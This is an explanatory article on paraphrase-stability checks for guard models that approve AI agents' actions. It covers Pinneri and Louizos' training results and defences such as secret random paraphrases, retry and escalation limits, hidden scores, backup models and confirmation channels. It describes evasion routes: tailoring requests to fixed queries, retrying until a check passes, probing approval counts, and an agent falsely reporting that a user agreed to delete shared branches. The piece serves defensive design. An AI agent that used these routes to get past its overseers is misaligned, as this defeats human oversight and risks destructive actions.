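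The average often produced the fewest flips, partly by pushing scores towards "safe". Accuracy on BeaverTails, a set of responses with human safety labels, fell slightly. Pinneri and Louizos describe such a model as robust only "in a trivial sense", since a model that labels everything safe never changes its verdict.

Their own method chooses the target according to how the scores are spread:

- If a few paraphrases score much safer than the rest, the target is low, such as the 25th percentile.
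- If a few score much less safe than the rest, the target is high, such as the 75th percentile.
- If the scores are roughly symmetrical, the target is slightly below the middle, such as the 40th percentile.

The second rule can conflict with a stability check. When the model scores most paraphrases as safe and a few as unsafe, the check treats the few low scores as a warning, while the training teaches the model to ignore them. The training helps if those scores were mistakes, but does harm if they were the only correct ones.

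Accuracy improved with this method, though by much less than stability did. Pinneri and Louizos report an average accuracy gain of about 2.5 per cent relative to each model's starting accuracy, which is 1.6 percentage points across the six guard models. The models' average flip rate fell by 21 points, from 36 to 15 per cent. The gap is clearest in the smaller ShieldGemma model, whose flip rate fell from 35 to 7 per cent while its accuracy rose only from 48 to 49 per cent, so it still misjudged about half of the test responses.

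The flip rates and accuracy figures come from different sets of text, so they don't show how many of the lost flips would have exposed errors. The training did correct some mistakes. One guard model had given a safety score of 0.94 to a paraphrase of a statement that people with mental disabilities should be kept away from society, and after training the score fell to 0.41, which counts as unsafe. The training also cut calibration error by up to 40 per cent. Pinneri and Louizos didn't test the training against attackers.

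A more accurate overseer can make the whole system worse. Suppose training reduces the wrong approvals in the earlier example from 50 to 45, but raises the share of them that never flip from 60 to 90 per cent. It also cuts the share of right approvals that flip from 5 to 1 per cent.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate without a stability check | 5.0% | 4.5% |
| Cases escalated per 1,000 approvals | 68 | 14 |
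| Error rate among accepted approvals | 3.2% | 4.1% |

The trained overseer makes fewer mistakes and sends far fewer cases to a reviewer, but more mistakes get through. The shorter queue might still justify this, especially if reviewers catch few errors anyway. A builder should measure the stability of wrong approvals again after such training, because fewer flips don't necessarily mean fewer errors. Keeping the original overseer for the repeated queries may also be worthwhile, so that its disagreements can still serve as a warning.

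### Which countermeasures help?

**Secret random perturbations** make it harder to tailor an input to the queries an approver will use. Suppose an approver always uses the same five wordings, and a harmful request gets approval under all five but under only 30 per cent of other wordings. The request will always pass. If the builder instead draws five wordings at random from a large secret pool, it will pass only about 0.2 per cent of the time (0.3⁵).

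Randomising the wording helps much less against an error that appears under nearly every wording. Attackers can also prepare for randomness without knowing which draw will be used. Tramèr and colleagues reduced one randomised classifier's accuracy from 35 to 15 per cent with an attack that took account of many possible draws.

**Limits on repeated attempts** are necessary because a random check gives an attacker a new chance of passing with each attempt. One classifier that Tramèr and colleagues studied was so variable that it mislabelled unaltered images 5 to 10 per cent of the time, so someone could defeat it by submitting the same image repeatedly. In the first example, the branch deletion has an 8 per cent chance of passing a five-query check. If the agent can try ten times, with new queries each time, the chance that at least one attempt passes is 55 per cent.

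A system should therefore treat repeated requests for the same action as one case and keep counting the earlier refusals. It needs to recognise the action by its effect, because otherwise a small change to the command could make the action look new.

**Limits on escalations from one source** reduce the damage from flooding. If each user can send 20 cases a day to reviewers, creating 600 unnecessary cases in a day takes 30 accounts. Once a user reaches the limit, any further unstable cases should stay blocked, since approving them automatically would reward flooding. The limit will sometimes inconvenience people whose legitimate work is unusual, and it offers little protection where new accounts are free. Reviewers can also look first at the cases that could do the most harm, so that a flood of minor requests doesn't delay review of a dangerous one.

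**Hiding the stability score** deprives an attacker of useful feedback. An agent that learns its request got four approvals out of five can change the request and see whether the count rises, whereas a plain refusal reveals less. But hiding the score won't stop a persistent attacker, because some of the attacks on image classifiers worked using only the final decision. The reviewer should still see how the verdicts split and why the approver refused.

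A developer can go further by keeping the stability check out of the training reward and using it only to audit the finished model. Training then doesn't directly favour outputs that pass the check. This protection weakens if the developer keeps adjusting the training until the model passes the audit, because that also selects for models that pass.

**A second model** can catch an input designed to fool the first, particularly if attackers can't query it. Tramèr and colleagues report that even the best attacks built on one image classifier usually fool a different one less than half the time. Secrecy matters because they also defeated thirteen defences, including one that relied on a deliberately diverse group of models they could examine. Capable language models also share many errors, so a false claim may persuade both the overseer and its backup.

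None of these measures helps if the agent falsely reports that the user agreed to delete the shared branches and every model accepts the report. The system needs to get the user's answer through a channel the agent can't write to, such as a confirmation prompt that lists the branches and shows that they are on the shared server.
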